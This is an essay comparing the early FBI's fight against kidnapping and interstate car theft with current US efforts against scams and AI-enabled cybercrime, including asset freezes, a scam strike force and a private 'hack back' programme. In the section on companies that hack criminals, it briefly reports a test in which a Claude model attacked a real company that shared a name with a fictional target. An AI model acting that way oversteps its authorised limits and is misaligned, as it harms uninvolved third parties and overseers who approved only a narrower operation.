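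On 18 June 1934, Congress authorised agents to carry firearms, serve warrants and make arrests. They could arrest someone without a warrant if they had reasonable grounds to believe he had committed a federal felony and if he was likely to escape before they could get one. For federal crimes, an agent now had much the same powers in every state as a policeman had in his own city. Agents shot John Dillinger in Chicago less than five weeks after gaining these powers.

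According to the FBI's history, the Bureau had about 650 employees, 441 of them agents, when Hoover took over in 1924. He dismissed those he thought unqualified, introduced regular inspections and, in 1928, set up a training course for new agents. The Bureau grew from about 30 field offices at the start of the 1930s to offices in 42 cities by the end of the decade, when it employed 654 agents and 1,141 other staff.

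Between 1924 and the end of the 1930s, the number of agents rose by about half, while the number of other employees rose more than fivefold. Many of the new employees probably filed and searched fingerprint cards. The Bureau had one agent for every 200,000 people in the country, and New York City alone employed more than twenty times as many police as the Bureau had agents. Any effect the Bureau had on crime in general must have come largely through its help to other forces.

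### The kidnapping record

The Bureau's reputation rested mainly on its kidnapping cases. Time's *Lindbergh Law and After*, published 26 months after the Act of June 1932, reported that federal agents had acted in 31 cases and that all but one of the victims had come home alive. The agents had helped to catch and convict 74 people. Two received death sentences, 16 life sentences, and the other 56 an average of about 21 years.

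This looks far better than the record before the Act. According to figures Cleveland Newton gave Congress, police in 1931 convicted about one person for every four kidnappings, whereas the federal cases produced more than two convictions each. The comparison makes the Bureau look better than it should, because its agents handled a few dozen notorious crimes against mostly wealthy families and could spend months on each.

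The survival rate is weaker evidence, because kidnappers who wanted money had a reason to return their victims. Haskell Bohn, the son of a refrigerator manufacturer in St. Paul, came home within a week after his father paid $12,000. The kidnappers of Brooke Hart, from San José, California, killed him almost at once, before anyone could have helped.

In the best cases, agents did what no local force could have done as easily. In July 1933, kidnappers seized Charles Urschel, an Oklahoma City oilman. After his release, he remembered that a plane had passed over the place where he was held at regular times each day. Agents used this to trace the gang to a farm in Texas, where they arrested Harvey Bailey. They caught George "Machine Gun" Kelly and his wife in Memphis, Tennessee, and a federal judge in Oklahoma City sentenced all three to life. The Oklahoma police would have needed co-operation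 from two other states, and time to extradite the suspects from each.

The states shared credit for many of the other successes. A Missouri court imposed a death sentence for the kidnapping of Mary McElroy, daughter of Kansas City's city manager, and state courts gave three people life sentences for kidnapping August Luer, a 77-year-old banker from Alton, Illinois.

One of the successes in Time's list was a serious miscarriage of justice. Federal agents suspected the Chicago gangster Roger Touhy of kidnapping the St. Paul brewer William Hamm, but a jury acquitted him. The agents then helped Illinois convict him of kidnapping a gambler, John Factor. Alvin Karpis, a member of a different gang, pleaded guilty to the Hamm kidnapping in 1936. In 1954 a federal judge found that nobody had kidnapped Factor, but Touhy was not released until 1959. A count of convictions cannot show how many were sound,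 and agents under pressure to solve every famous case had an incentive to settle on a suspect quickly.

### Whether federal policing cut crime

Shortly before the 1936 election, Franklin Roosevelt told a Brooklyn audience that his "successful war on crime" had made homes and businesses safer. The FBI's history similarly claims that new laws and better methods had led to the "arrest or demise of all the major gangsters by 1936".

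That is roughly true of the travelling gangs that robbed banks and kidnapped rich people. Dillinger was dead, and agents had captured Karpis in May 1936. State lines had helped these criminals most, so the federal laws probably deserve some of the credit. But organised crime in the cities lasted much longer. Thomas Dewey, a New York prosecutor, sent Charles "Lucky" Luciano to prison under state law in 1936. Louis Buchalter, who ran extortion rackets in New York, was free until 1939, and Frank Costello remained powerful into the 1950s. The federal government had imprisoned Al Capone, the most famous gangster, for tax evasion after a Treasury investigation.

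Crime in general did fall after 1933. *From War on Crime to Liberal Security State* (Gregory, 2020) points out that the government's powers over crime grew rapidly even as crime rates fell. Homicide figures are the most reliable, because the Census Bureau counted homicides from death certificates and had no stake in Hoover's reputation. The homicide rate fell by a third, from about 9.7 per 100,000 people in 1933 to about 6.4 in 1939. Most of the drop came after the 1934 laws, which fits Roosevelt's claim.

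It also fits other explanations. Prohibition ended in December 1933, six months before most of the new laws, which removed the trade that many gangs had been killing each other over. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects in the national figures. But repeal affected every city, whereas the Bureau investigated very few murders because murder remained, with few exceptions, a state crime.

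The economy is a less convincing explanation. The Depression was at its worst in 1933 and recovery began soon after, so if crime rose and fell with hardship, it should have fallen. But the murder rate kept falling even when the sharp recession of 1937 and 1938 put millions of people out of work again. Tougher punishment could also have contributed. Gregory finds that imprisonment, parole and probation all reached record levels under Roosevelt. But the states held most of the country's prisoners, so the Bureau would not deserve most of the credit for this.

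For other crimes, the national figures came from the Bureau itself, which the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement had opposed because the Bureau had a stake in them. The Bureau's interests changed, though, as the administration benefited from evidence of a crisis in 1934, when it wanted new laws, and from evidence of success by 1936. Local police recorded the crimes, which limited how far Washington could alter the totals. But the number of cities sending returns changed from year to year, so a rise or fall could simply reflect which cities had taken part.

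The early evidence does not show that owners became more likely to get stolen cars back, even though the Bureau should have made the most difference to car theft, which supplied more than half of its convictions in 1929. The recovery rate in the dealers' 28 cities was 79 per cent in 1918, and the insurance agent's figures for 1921 imply 73 per cent. Another set of figures, for the year to October 1921, gives a much lower rate of about 28 per cent, with 7,431 cars reported stolen and 2,099 recovered. Automobile and American Life's *Stealing Cars* (2018) takes this as a sign that organised thieves, not joyriders, were responsible. But this set contains only about an eighth as many thefts as the insurance agent counted, and it may have left out cars that turned up within a day or two, most of which joyriders had taken.

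The Act had little room to improve the recovery of stolen cars in Los Angeles. According to Automobile and American Life, police there already recovered 85 per cent of stolen cars in 1916, and 89 per cent a decade later, although thefts had risen from about 1,300 to more than 10,000. During the same years, carmakers fitted better locks and states kept better ownership records. A fair test of the Act would compare cities near state borders with cities far from them, before and after 1919, but the surviving figures are too patchy.

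## Investigators for AI-assisted crime

Much of the Bureau's work for local police in the 1930s was clerical, such as matching the fingerprint cards they mailed to Washington. The closest modern equivalent is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where staff can link reports that no single police force could connect.

### One complaint from Iowa

Suppose the Iowa woman who lost $100,000 to a fake trading platform goes to her local police. They may well tell her to file a complaint on the centre's website, where she would enter the bank accounts, phone numbers, email addresses and websites the scammers used, along with the details of each payment.

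According to an FBI brochure, the centre's staff then analyse what victims submit, combine related complaints into a referral, and send it to local, state, federal or foreign police "for potential investigation". They do not investigate cases themselves. If her complaint matches no others, it may sit in the database until a matching one arrives.

Matching complaints can turn a hopeless case into a strong one. In San Diego, the FBI used complaints to connect more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims to one network that preyed on older people, with losses of about $40 million. In November 2025, more than 100 officers carried out searches and arrests, and 19 people were in custody by the end. A detective with only one of those victims would have seen a single loss, about $80,000 on average, and had no reason to suspect a network.

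The fingerprint file did much the same for burglars who changed their names. But its matches identified a man already in a cell, whereas a match between complaints usually produces a bank account or a phone number. That is enough when part of the network is in the United States, as in San Diego, or when foreign police are willing to act. Complaints showing $48.7 million in losses helped persuade Indian investigators to pursue the call centre near Delhi that they raided in December 2025.

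### Freezing the money

If the Iowa woman made her last payment by bank transfer and reported it quickly, the FBI may be able to stop it. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* sets out the steps. The centre's Recovery Asset Team, which dates from 2018, checks that the complaint meets its criteria, then sends the transaction details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. The team tells the local FBI office only after the bank has replied. For transfers abroad, the FBI's older guidance required an amount of at least $50,000, sent within the previous 72 hours.

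The named contact matters. In August 2025, house buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster who had posed as their lawyers by email. The buyers told their own bank, and their real lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to the centre, the team contacted the receiving bank, which confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold.

| Freeze requests in 2025 | To US accounts | To accounts abroad |
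|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,574 | 326 |
| Money stolen | $833 million | $331 million |
| Money frozen | $507 million | $172 million |
| Share frozen | 61 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Average theft | $233,000 | $1.02 million |

The team does surprisingly well abroad, where it has to work through the Treasury, FBI offices in other countries and foreign police. But it mostly handles large thefts. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints in 2025, and only 642 of these, about one in 300, led to a freeze request. Many of the other complainants had lost nothing or had not paid through a bank.

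Thieves also try to move money faster than it can be frozen. When they take over a victim's bank account, they may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks. The team can follow money to a second account if it learns of the next transfer in time. The account holders are not always criminals. The owner of the account that received $1.3 million from a victim in Missouri was also being cheated, and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

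If the Iowa woman paid in cryptocurrency, a bank freeze is unlikely to help, and her best chance would have been a warning before she finished paying. Since January 2024 the FBI and the Secret Service have run Operation Level Up, which finds victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and tells them about the scam. They had contacted more than 8,000 people by the end of 2025. The FBI estimates that the 3,780 people it reached that year would otherwise have lost about $226 million more, or $60,000 each. This figure is less certain than a total of money frozen by banks. Agents also referred 38 of them to specialists because of suicide risk.

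### Too small for the FBI, too hard for the local police

Federal law sets no minimum loss for wire fraud. Each US Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, decides which cases to take, and many offices have unpublished internal thresholds. The Iowa woman therefore cannot look up whether $100,000 is enough. Reddick (2026), in *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*, reports that victims of online scams commonly complain that their cases are typically too small for a federal investigation and too difficult for local police.

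The Bureau of the 1920s was far less selective. Rae Brooks went to federal prison over two stolen cars, one of them worth $1,000, about $18,000 in today's money. The Iowa woman lost more than five times as much. But Brooks's case was easy to investigate because he was in South Dakota with the cars. Hers would start with a false name and a trail of payments leading abroad, so an agent would want to know of many victims before opening a case.

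The GUARD Act, which the House passed on 15 September 2026, is meant to help local police with the cases that remain. It would let them spend money from five existing Justice Department grant programmes on fraud investigations. They could hire analysts, train officers, buy software that traces cryptocurrency, and appoint a contact for banks. Clark Flynt-Barr of AARP, which represents older Americans, said scam victims had told it "over and over" that their local police lacked the right tools. The Senate has had its own version on its calendar since February, but both bills will lapse unless Congress passes a final version by early January 2027.

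According to Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready*, local forces are trained and funded to pursue one case at a time, and few police academies teach recruits to recognise computer crime or the use of AI. But the Act would provide no new money, so a force that spent a grant on fraud would have less for other work.

Unlike the fingerprint file, the GUARD Act would also require each force to build up its own expertise. The Bureau did the specialist fingerprint work in Washington, so a sheriff with two deputies could use the file for the price of a stamp. The country has roughly 18,000 police forces, and most are too small to keep a cryptocurrency analyst busy. The Act is closer to the 1935 academy, which taught local officers to do the work themselves and was most useful to forces that could spare someone to attend. A national desk that traced payments for any force that asked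 would be closer to the fingerprint file.

Local skills would still be useful. A trained detective can get a warrant for the records of an American cryptocurrency exchange, or arrest a courier who comes to collect gold, but neither gives the detective power over the people in Cambodia who sent the courier.

### The Scam Center Strike Force

In November 2025 the Justice Department set up the Scam Center Strike Force, which is based in the US Attorney's office in Washington and brings together prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service. It investigates the worst scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and tries to identify their leaders, some of whom have links to Chinese organised crime. It also tries to shut off the American internet services and social media accounts that the compounds use.

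In September 2026 the Scam Center Strike Force moved against Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run online marketplace where scammers buy services such as money laundering. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) reports that the strike force also restrained $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency in one day, meaning it used a legal order to stop anyone from moving the money.

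By late November the Strike Force had restrained just over $1 billion, about a seventh of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) gives a far larger total for the government's wider campaign against scams. One case may explain most of the difference. In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn moved to take about $15 billion in bitcoin from the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate, whom they accused of running scam compounds.

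Little of this money may have reached victims so far. Bureaucracy Times' *The Strike Force Counts What It Freezes* (2026) notes that the public record does not show how much has. Stone (2026), in *DOJ Scam Crackdown Reaches 800 Defendants and Freezes $1 Billion in Crypto*, explains that a court must approve the forfeiture before the government can pay anyone. In the 1920s, police who found a stolen car could return it to its owner. Money from a scam compound has usually passed through many accounts and been mixed with other victims' money, so a court may also have to decide how to divide it.

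The campaign has also led to prosecutions. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 November that it had acted against more than 800 defendants in over 400 cases since President Trump ordered a crackdown on 6 March. The defendants ranged from people in foreign scam compounds to prisoners in Georgia who phoned people and falsely told them they had missed jury duty. Defendants charged while abroad may not have been arrested, so the number of defendants is a poor guide to how many scammers the campaign has stopped.

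### Success without an arrest

On 9 September 2026 the FBI published its first public strategy for fighting hackers. The FBI says it gives priority to "arrests, prosecutions, and extraditions wherever they are achievable". But it concedes that many hackers work from countries where US police cannot easily reach them, so it will also judge itself by servers and networks put out of action, money seized, and criminal tools dismantled.

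The 1934 laws, by contrast, gave agents authority in every state so that they could pursue a man like Dillinger until they caught him. The Bureau did count recovered cars in the 1920s, but the recoveries were a by-product of catching thieves. Under the 2026 strategy, the FBI can still do useful work when a hacker remains free, as many will, by making his next crime slower and more expensive.

This makes sense for victims, who benefit when an attack stops even if no one goes to prison. In 2025 the FBI and Microsoft took down the network behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Its operators, wherever they lived, could no longer collect data through that network.

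The drawback is that disruption wears off. Seizing a hacker's server may stop him for only a few days, compared with years for a prison sentence. The messaging service Telegram shut down Xinbi's channels in May 2025, yet the marketplace was still important enough for the Strike Force to target sixteen months later. AI probably shortens the interruption, because it is good at rebuilding lost software. If the criminal's tool is an open-weight model, police cannot dismantle it at all.

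Counting operations would therefore reward the FBI for taking down the same group five times. A better measure would be how long a group stays out of action, or how much its victims lose in the following year. But Matishak (2026) reports in *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* that Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's Cyber Division, expects to use the same measures as the rest of the bureau, such as arrests, money recovered and victims engaged. The FBI had no plan yet for carrying out the strategy, and no deadline for writing one.

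Leatherman also said that the FBI had carried out 50 co-ordinated operations since the start of 2025, and that it would act more often instead of waiting for the best opportunity. Acting early can protect victims, but it also warns suspects, and investigators may lose the chance to arrest them later. Leatherman cited a fall in ransomware payments as evidence that the approach works. However, ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 14 per cent in 2025, from 3,156 to 3,611. More victims may be refusing to pay, which could explain why payments fell while complaints rose, but the rise suggests that hackers had not yet given up.

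### Countershift

The FBI is also trying to prevent attacks. On 30 November 2026 it began Countershift, a campaign that runs until 1 March 2027 and involves all 55 of its field offices. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) describes it as open to large companies, small shops, utilities, banks, county governments and police departments. Specialists from the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency will help them use AI to stop automated break-ins, protect the passwords and keys built into software, find malicious code in updates, secure their own AI systems, check who is asking for access, and keep working during an attack.

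Most businesses first meet their local FBI office after an attack. The bureau hopes that meeting them earlier will slow the growth of its caseload. Hoover had little reason to pursue prevention for that purpose, because his budget depended on a growing caseload.

The advice could help a lot even against hackers who use AI. In *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026), Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the Cyber Division, said that attackers still exploit basic mistakes, and that measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login would prevent most of the harm. Anthropic's finding that the hackers it caught relied on known techniques supports this. But his colleague Colleen Ferranti said that AI is finding software flaws so quickly that organisations must now install security updates continuously instead of once a quarter. A small county government may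 find that hard to keep up after the FBI's three months of help end.

Countershift will do little for people like the Iowa woman because it is about break-ins. Fraud accounted for almost 85 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

### Companies that hack criminals

Private companies helped fight car theft from the start, but insurers mostly supplied information while police and federal agents made the arrests. Technology companies now do more than supply information. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit takes down criminals' servers, usually with a court order, and Google recently set up a unit to disrupt hackers.

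The Trump administration's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, creates a programme in which approved American companies may break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. They may spy on a group or damage its systems and data. Without the government's authority, either would normally be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

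A company may learn of a target from a paying client or from a police force. It then proposes an operation to the programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, who must consult each other and approve each operation in writing. They cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as an armed attack under international law. If the company finds it has entered an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report the mistake. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

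The directors had until 11 October to write the detailed rules. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 15 October, in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, that the administration was still finding people to lead the programme and had not settled how to pay the companies or protect them from legal claims.

The case for using private companies rests on speed and scale. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some large companies own vast networks and have intelligence that rivals a government's, while officials already have more work than they can handle. Small specialist firms could also take on jobs that the usual defence contractors would not.

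Much of that speed could disappear while companies wait for written approval, especially if officials have to work out whether a gang has government backing. CSIS warns that this could take months, since Russian, North Korean and Chinese hackers often mix state work with ordinary crime. The memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, though CSIS says it forbids attacks on any group associated with a state. Officials are to assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This makes approval faster, and it makes American companies more likely to attack hackers whom a foreign government protects. *Private Sector Hackers*, by the law firm Steptoe, warns that such operations could provoke hostile states into attacking more American companies.

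Companies also have legal worries. According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), it is unclear whether the hacking law's exemption for law enforcement covers contractors, so anyone they harmed might sue. A US contract also does not protect them from prosecution in the country where the targeted computers are. Bailey, in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that companies large enough to make a difference will accept such poorly defined risks. If he is right, the programme would attract smaller firms with less to lose, which may not be the most careful.

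AI agents would add to the danger. Crowell's *License to Hack* warns that using them makes an operation more likely to exceed what officials approved. The test in which a Claude model attacked a real company because it shared a name with a fictional target shows how that could happen.

CSIS suggests starting with a trial in which companies seize criminals' cryptocurrency. This seems the best use of the programme, because a court can return money taken from the wrong person, but a hospital's records may be lost for good if a company wipes the wrong server. Seizures could also help fraud victims, who otherwise have little to gain from companies that choose targets on behalf of paying clients.

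### Three thousand complaints a day

In 2025 the FBI received almost 3,000 complaints a day. It has roughly 13,000 agents for all its work, from terrorism to bank robbery. That is about one for every 26,000 Americans, compared with one for every 200,000 in the late 1930s. But even if every agent worked only on these complaints, each would receive about 78 a year, or one every three working days. The Justice Department's 400 cases since March compare with probably about 700,000 complaints from the public over the same period.

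These figures overstate the task, because investigators need to catch offenders, not answer every complaint. A prosecutor needs to prove only one message in a wire fraud scheme, so a gang that uses AI to cheat 10,000 people does not take a thousand times as much work to investigate as one that cheats ten. AI does add work when it enables people to commit crimes they could not have committed without it, because each new offender needs a separate investigation.

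The FBI intends to use AI to sort large collections of data, analyse malicious software, map criminals' networks and decide which victims to warn first. Its director, Kash Patel, said in October 2026 that it had more than 140 uses for AI, according to WRGA's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026). A few weeks earlier he had said that the FBI's use of AI was up 605 per cent since he became director. Ferreira (2026) called that figure seemingly unsupported in *Kash Patel says that AI use at the FBI has 'increased by 605%'*. If he was counting the same thing both times, the FBI went from about 20 uses to more than 140. Neither figure measures how many more cases the FBI solved.

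AI should help investigators most by connecting complaints. A Henry examiner could search two million fingerprint cards only because a code told him where to look. Scammers constantly change their names and phone numbers, but software can also compare their wording, payment routes and fake website designs. It can also translate chat logs from other languages, which would once have taken weeks.

AI will help less with the rest of an investigation. Agents still have to interview victims, persuade a judge to issue a warrant, and wait for foreign police to reply. If reading and sorting take up half the hours in a typical case, an AI system that did both instantly would only double the number of cases the same agents could finish.

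Investigators could warn many more victims, because a warning requires no warrant or arrest. Operation Level Up reached only 3,780 people in 2025, while 72,984 complained of investment fraud that year. AI could identify likely victims and even call them, but people who have learned to distrust unexpected calls from the FBI would have good reason to hang up on an automated one. The FBI received 32,424 complaints in 2025 about criminals posing as government officials, nearly twice as many as in 2024.

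## Plates, titles, serial numbers and radio

The Bureau's fingerprint file could identify someone in custody, but police often found stolen cars with nobody in them. They had to find out who owned a car before they could return it or charge the person selling it. The federal government kept no register of car owners. States, carmakers and insurance companies built the records that made cars traceable, and thieves found ways around all of these records.

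| Record | Who issued it | What it connected | How thieves got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plate and registration card | The state, usually every year | A plate number to a car and its registered owner | Swapping plates, or registering the car with a false bill of sale |
| Certificate of title | The state, once for each owner | The car's engine and serial numbers to its legal owner | Forging or stealing a certificate, or selling the car in a state that issued none |
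| Engine and serial numbers | The carmaker | The car to the factory's record of it | Grinding off the numbers and stamping new ones |
| Driver's licence | The state | A person to permission to drive | Driving without one, or in a state that required none |

Maryland issued official metal plates from 1910. Plates were the most useful of these records during a chase because a witness could read one from across the street, but a thief could change one in a few minutes with a spanner. States also did not always accept one another's plates. According to Baltimore City Police History's *Maryland Tag Plate History*, Maryland drivers needed a second set of plates and a second licence to enter Washington until 1924.

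Drivers' licences did the least against car theft because they recorded nothing about the car. States were also slow to adopt them. A federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), lists 13 states with a licence law by the end of 1919 and 29 of the 48 by the end of 1934. Illinois, where John Dillinger hid, had no licence law until 1939. Missouri licensed drivers from 1903 but did not test them until 1952.

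### How a certificate of title worked

Registration was weakest when a car changed hands. Von Thaden (1929) wrote in *Reducing Automobile Thefts* that a new owner in some states could register a car with "practically no check on the actual ownership". The pamphlet discussed the model title law that a national road safety conference had drafted in 1926. Minnesota, which still had no title law in 1950, used the registration card as proof of ownership. The seller signed a bill of sale on the back in front of a notary, who could confirm the signature but had no record showing whether the car was stolen.

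Under the model law, the owner held a separate certificate of title and signed it over to the buyer. The buyer sent it to the state vehicle department with an application giving the car's make, type, engine number, serial number and any debts secured on it. A clerk then looked up both numbers in indexes of registered and stolen cars. If the thief had left the original numbers alone, the clerk would find that the car belonged to someone else. If he had changed only one, an expert could tell that the two did not belong together, according to *How Can We Reduce Auto Thefts?* (Hoey, 1929), an article in the US Chamber of Commerce's magazine.

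The law also required police and sheriffs to report stolen cars to the department, which also filed reports from other states. Used-car dealers needed a licence and had to keep records of what they bought and sold. A rightful owner whose car had ruined numbers would have failed the clerk's check, so the department could assign the car a new number.

Von Thaden thought these checks would make a stolen car unsaleable, but thieves altered the numbers or took the car apart and sold the pieces. In 1925 Joe Newell, who ran a car theft bureau in Des Moines, Iowa, said that altering the numbers was "the first thing a thief does to a car", according to Automobile and American Life (2014).

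*Automobile Theft* (Savitz, 1959) lists several kinds of title fraud. Thieves pasted a new description over the old one, burgled dealers' offices for certificates, or bought a car and reported its title lost to get a duplicate. The cleverest method was to buy a wreck for its title, steal a similar car and move the wreck's numbers on to it. Both the certificate and the numbers were then genuine, so a clerk looking them up would find nothing wrong.

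### The states without title laws

A simpler method was to register the stolen car in a state that did not check ownership. In August 1929 Arizona's vehicle superintendent, E. M. Whitworth, complained that his state had become a "dumping ground" for stolen cars. *Motor Vehicle Superintendent Declares War On Illegal Custody and Operation* (Whitworth, 1929) describes how thieves took cars from Los Angeles and other cities, altered the numbers, and used a false bill of sale to register the cars in a state with no title law. They then drove them to Arizona with real registration papers and sold them. Some of the cars went on to Mexico and later came back across the border.

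Whitworth ordered inspectors and police to seize any car with unexplained numbers or doubtful papers, and they soon seized about 40. Arizona had a title law, but the thieves had avoided it by getting their papers elsewhere. Every state that adopted a title law therefore made states without one more attractive to thieves.

Nine states had title laws by 1919, and by early 1929 about 20 checked new registrations at a central office. Hoey blamed the slow adoption on state pride, since legislatures distrusted laws from elsewhere and altered the model law "to give it local color". Some also worried about the cost, although the model law's fees covered its expenses. Time reported that in the early 1930s, when thieves were taking nearly 100 cars a day in and around Chicago, Illinois legislators talked of repealing a strict new theft law because it might cost money to enforce. The Minnesota Legislative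 Research Committee's *Registration and Title of Motor Vehicle* (1950) counted 16 states without title laws, and Savitz counted 12 in 1959. In 1972, Maine's legislature was considering a bill to create a title law.

### Whether title laws reduced theft

In 1926, according to Hoey, thieves took and kept 5.3 cars for every 1,000 registered in seven cities in states without title laws, compared with 2.7 in 14 cities in states with them. The laws may not explain the whole difference, because the first group had almost twice as many registered cars per city, and bigger cities may have had more professional thieves. Counting only unrecovered cars was sensible, because a title law mainly stops thieves who want to sell.

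Car thefts fell more dramatically in Chicago, from about 35,000 in 1932 to 13,000 in 1934 and 3,500 in 1936, according to Savitz. He mainly credits the special car-theft court that the city set up in 1934, but Illinois also adopted a title law that year. Thefts had already begun to fall in 1933. Insurers were also setting up a central salvage bureau to fight the trade in stolen parts, and carmakers were fitting better locks. Part of the fall was a return to normal after thefts quadrupled between 1930 and 1931, but the 1936 figure was still about half that of 1930. The title law probably helped, but its effect cannot be separated from the court's in the Chicago figures.

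Across the country, police and insurers recovered a growing share of stolen cars. An insurance agent's figures imply about 73 per cent for 1921, and insurers reported 86 per cent for 1930 and 82 per cent for 1931. The FBI put the figure at 93 per cent in 1956. Hoey credited the improvement in the 1920s to title laws, but recovery also depends on the type of thief. By 1956, 73 per cent of the people arrested for car theft were under 18, and most young thieves were joyriding. Joyriders usually abandon the car nearby, so police can return it with little tracing. One estimate given to a Senate subcommittee in the 1950s attributed only 2 per cent of thefts to commercial rings.

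### One seized car, 1923

The records helped police only if someone searched them. During Prohibition, agents who caught bootleggers often seized their cars, and some of these turned out to be stolen from owners who might have had nothing to do with the liquor. The Bureau opened a separate class of files for such cases in March 1923, and the National Archives' *Classification 22* describes how it handled them.

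After the Prohibition agents reported the car to the Bureau, the Bureau asked the insurers' Automobile Protective and Information Bureau (APIB), which ran the national list of stolen cars, to trace the owner. The APIB passed the request to a local detective agency that a group of insurers maintained. The detectives could check the car's numbers against the list or ask the carmaker, whose factory records matched each serial number to a car. The Bureau gave the case to one of its own field offices only if the detectives failed. If the car had come from another state, the inquiry could lead to a prosecution under the Dyer Act.

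So a federal agency that already had the car had to ask a private organisation who owned it. This was quick and cost taxpayers little, but how useful the list was depended on which cars insurers covered. Hoey wrote in 1929 that more than two-thirds of motor vehicles had no theft insurance. If the APIB still listed only insured cars, it would have missed the rest, which a title state's stolen-car index was supposed to include.

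### Why insurers paid

The APIB began with the theft of three Chalmers cars from Chicago streets in the summer of 1912. Each car had a different insurer. Fred Sauter, who worked for one of the insurers, saw that searching for all the cars together made more sense than having each company follow its own leads, according to Claims Journal (2012).

Insurers passed some of their losses on to customers. Leonidas Dyer told Congress in 1919 that theft insurance for cheaper cars had doubled in price in a year and that their owners were struggling to get it at all. But a company that charged too much would lose customers, while recovering a stolen car saved it most of the claim. Car thefts still cost $20.3 million in 1927, by one industry estimate.

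Insurers' detectives might find a car in another state, but however much the insurers spent, the detectives could not arrest the man who had it, and the local police might not bother. This gave insurers a strong reason to lobby for the Dyer Act, which let federal officers pursue him. Fire insurers sponsored the earlier model title law for a similar reason, since it would make the states do part of the checking.

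The insurers also taught police how to identify cars and encouraged forces to set up theft squads. Automobile and American Life's *The Origins of the National Automobile Theft Bureau (NATB)* (2014) calls the insurers' operation a private police force whose relations with the police were often uneasy. Insurance men could be corrupt too, and in 1914 an adjuster and a chauffeur were accused of making a small fortune from stolen cars. Regional groups of insurers had formed their own bureaus, and in 1926 General Motors' comptroller pushed them to unite. The APIB and the others merged into the National Automobile Theft Bureau in 1927.

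### State police and highway patrols

A title clerk could stop a sale, but someone still had to find the car on the road. State police and highway patrols could follow it through every county in their state, which a sheriff usually could not. They were the states' response to the car, and they developed unevenly. Pennsylvania's force was 26 years older than Missouri's highway patrol. *Automobile and American Life* reports that state governments' spending on police work rose from about $98 million in 1915 to $117 million in 1927. Prices rose much faster over the same period.

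State forces could also afford specialists. In the autumn of 1935, two hunters in California told friends in the police about a ranch that looked like a wrecking yard. The local officers called in the California Highway Patrol's Bureau of Auto Thefts, which had trained its men to recognise cars and parts. The bureau traced at least 40 stolen cars to the ranch, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Depression-era car thieves found Classics a ‘steal’*. The two men who ran the ranch had fled, but police caught them in February 1936 and both went back to prison.

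### Radio and teletype

Detroit's police commissioner, William Rutledge, began experimenting with radios in patrol cars in 1921. Federal regulators treated his station as a broadcaster and insisted that it provide entertainment, so it played "Yankee Doodle Dandy" before giving orders to the police, according to Cohen's *The Dragnet* (2013). The system became reliable only after 7 April 1928, when the police began broadcasting on their own frequency.

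The radios were one-way, so crews could listen but not reply. A dispatcher at headquarters read out and repeated each alarm, reaching every radio car in the city within four to six seconds of the report. *Radio and Crime Detection*, an article from December 1929, credits the cars with 800 arrests in 15 months, at an average of less than 90 seconds each. The police had sent more than 15,000 messages, over half of them orders to go to a crime scene, so at most about one such order in nine led to one of these arrests. The average leaves out every call where the police arrived too late, so it does not measure how fast they usually responded.

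Police also radioed the plate numbers of stolen cars. In July 1935 a woman in Ramsey, New Jersey, told an officer that a Brooklyn driver had nearly forced her into a ditch, and gave him the plate number. The officer telephoned headquarters from a garage. Four minutes later, as the alarm was going out, another officer saw the car in Ho-Ho-Kus and arrested the driver. This worked because she reported the incident at once. When an owner discovered a car theft the next morning, the thief already had several hours' start, so radio was probably more useful against bank robbers than against car thieves.

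Anyone with the right receiver could listen to police broadcasts. Crowds sometimes reached a crime scene before the police and got in their way, and newspapers reported that criminals used the broadcasts to plan their escape. New York sent its messages in code from 1929. Two-way sets, which let officers report what they saw, became common from 1932.

Cities often had to raise the money for police radio themselves. In Indianapolis, 217 contributors gave about $12,000 for a station and ten radio cars, according to *A New Arm of the Law* (Peters, 1930). By the end of 1929, Seattle, Cincinnati and Beaumont, Texas, had also built or begun building police radio stations.

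A city's police radio station was little help once the car had left town, unless other forces were listening. The police chief of Tulare, California, planned to put receivers in the highway patrol cars north and south of his town to watch for fugitives on the main road. Over longer distances police used teletype, which printed a typed message on machines at other police stations. New Jersey's state police built a statewide system in the 1930s with links to other states, and Pennsylvania and California had networks too. By 1942 a separate radio network carried police messages in Morse code between about 100 stations in 40 states (*1942 Police Radiotelegraph Network*, 2022). Some stations worked only within their own state, and others relayed messages across the country.

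These links carried an alarm across a state line faster than any car, and the officers who received it already had authority to make arrests in their own state. But the alarm had to reach them in time, and a constable who stopped an unfamiliar car still could not search a national list from the roadside.

### Half a century of unfinished work

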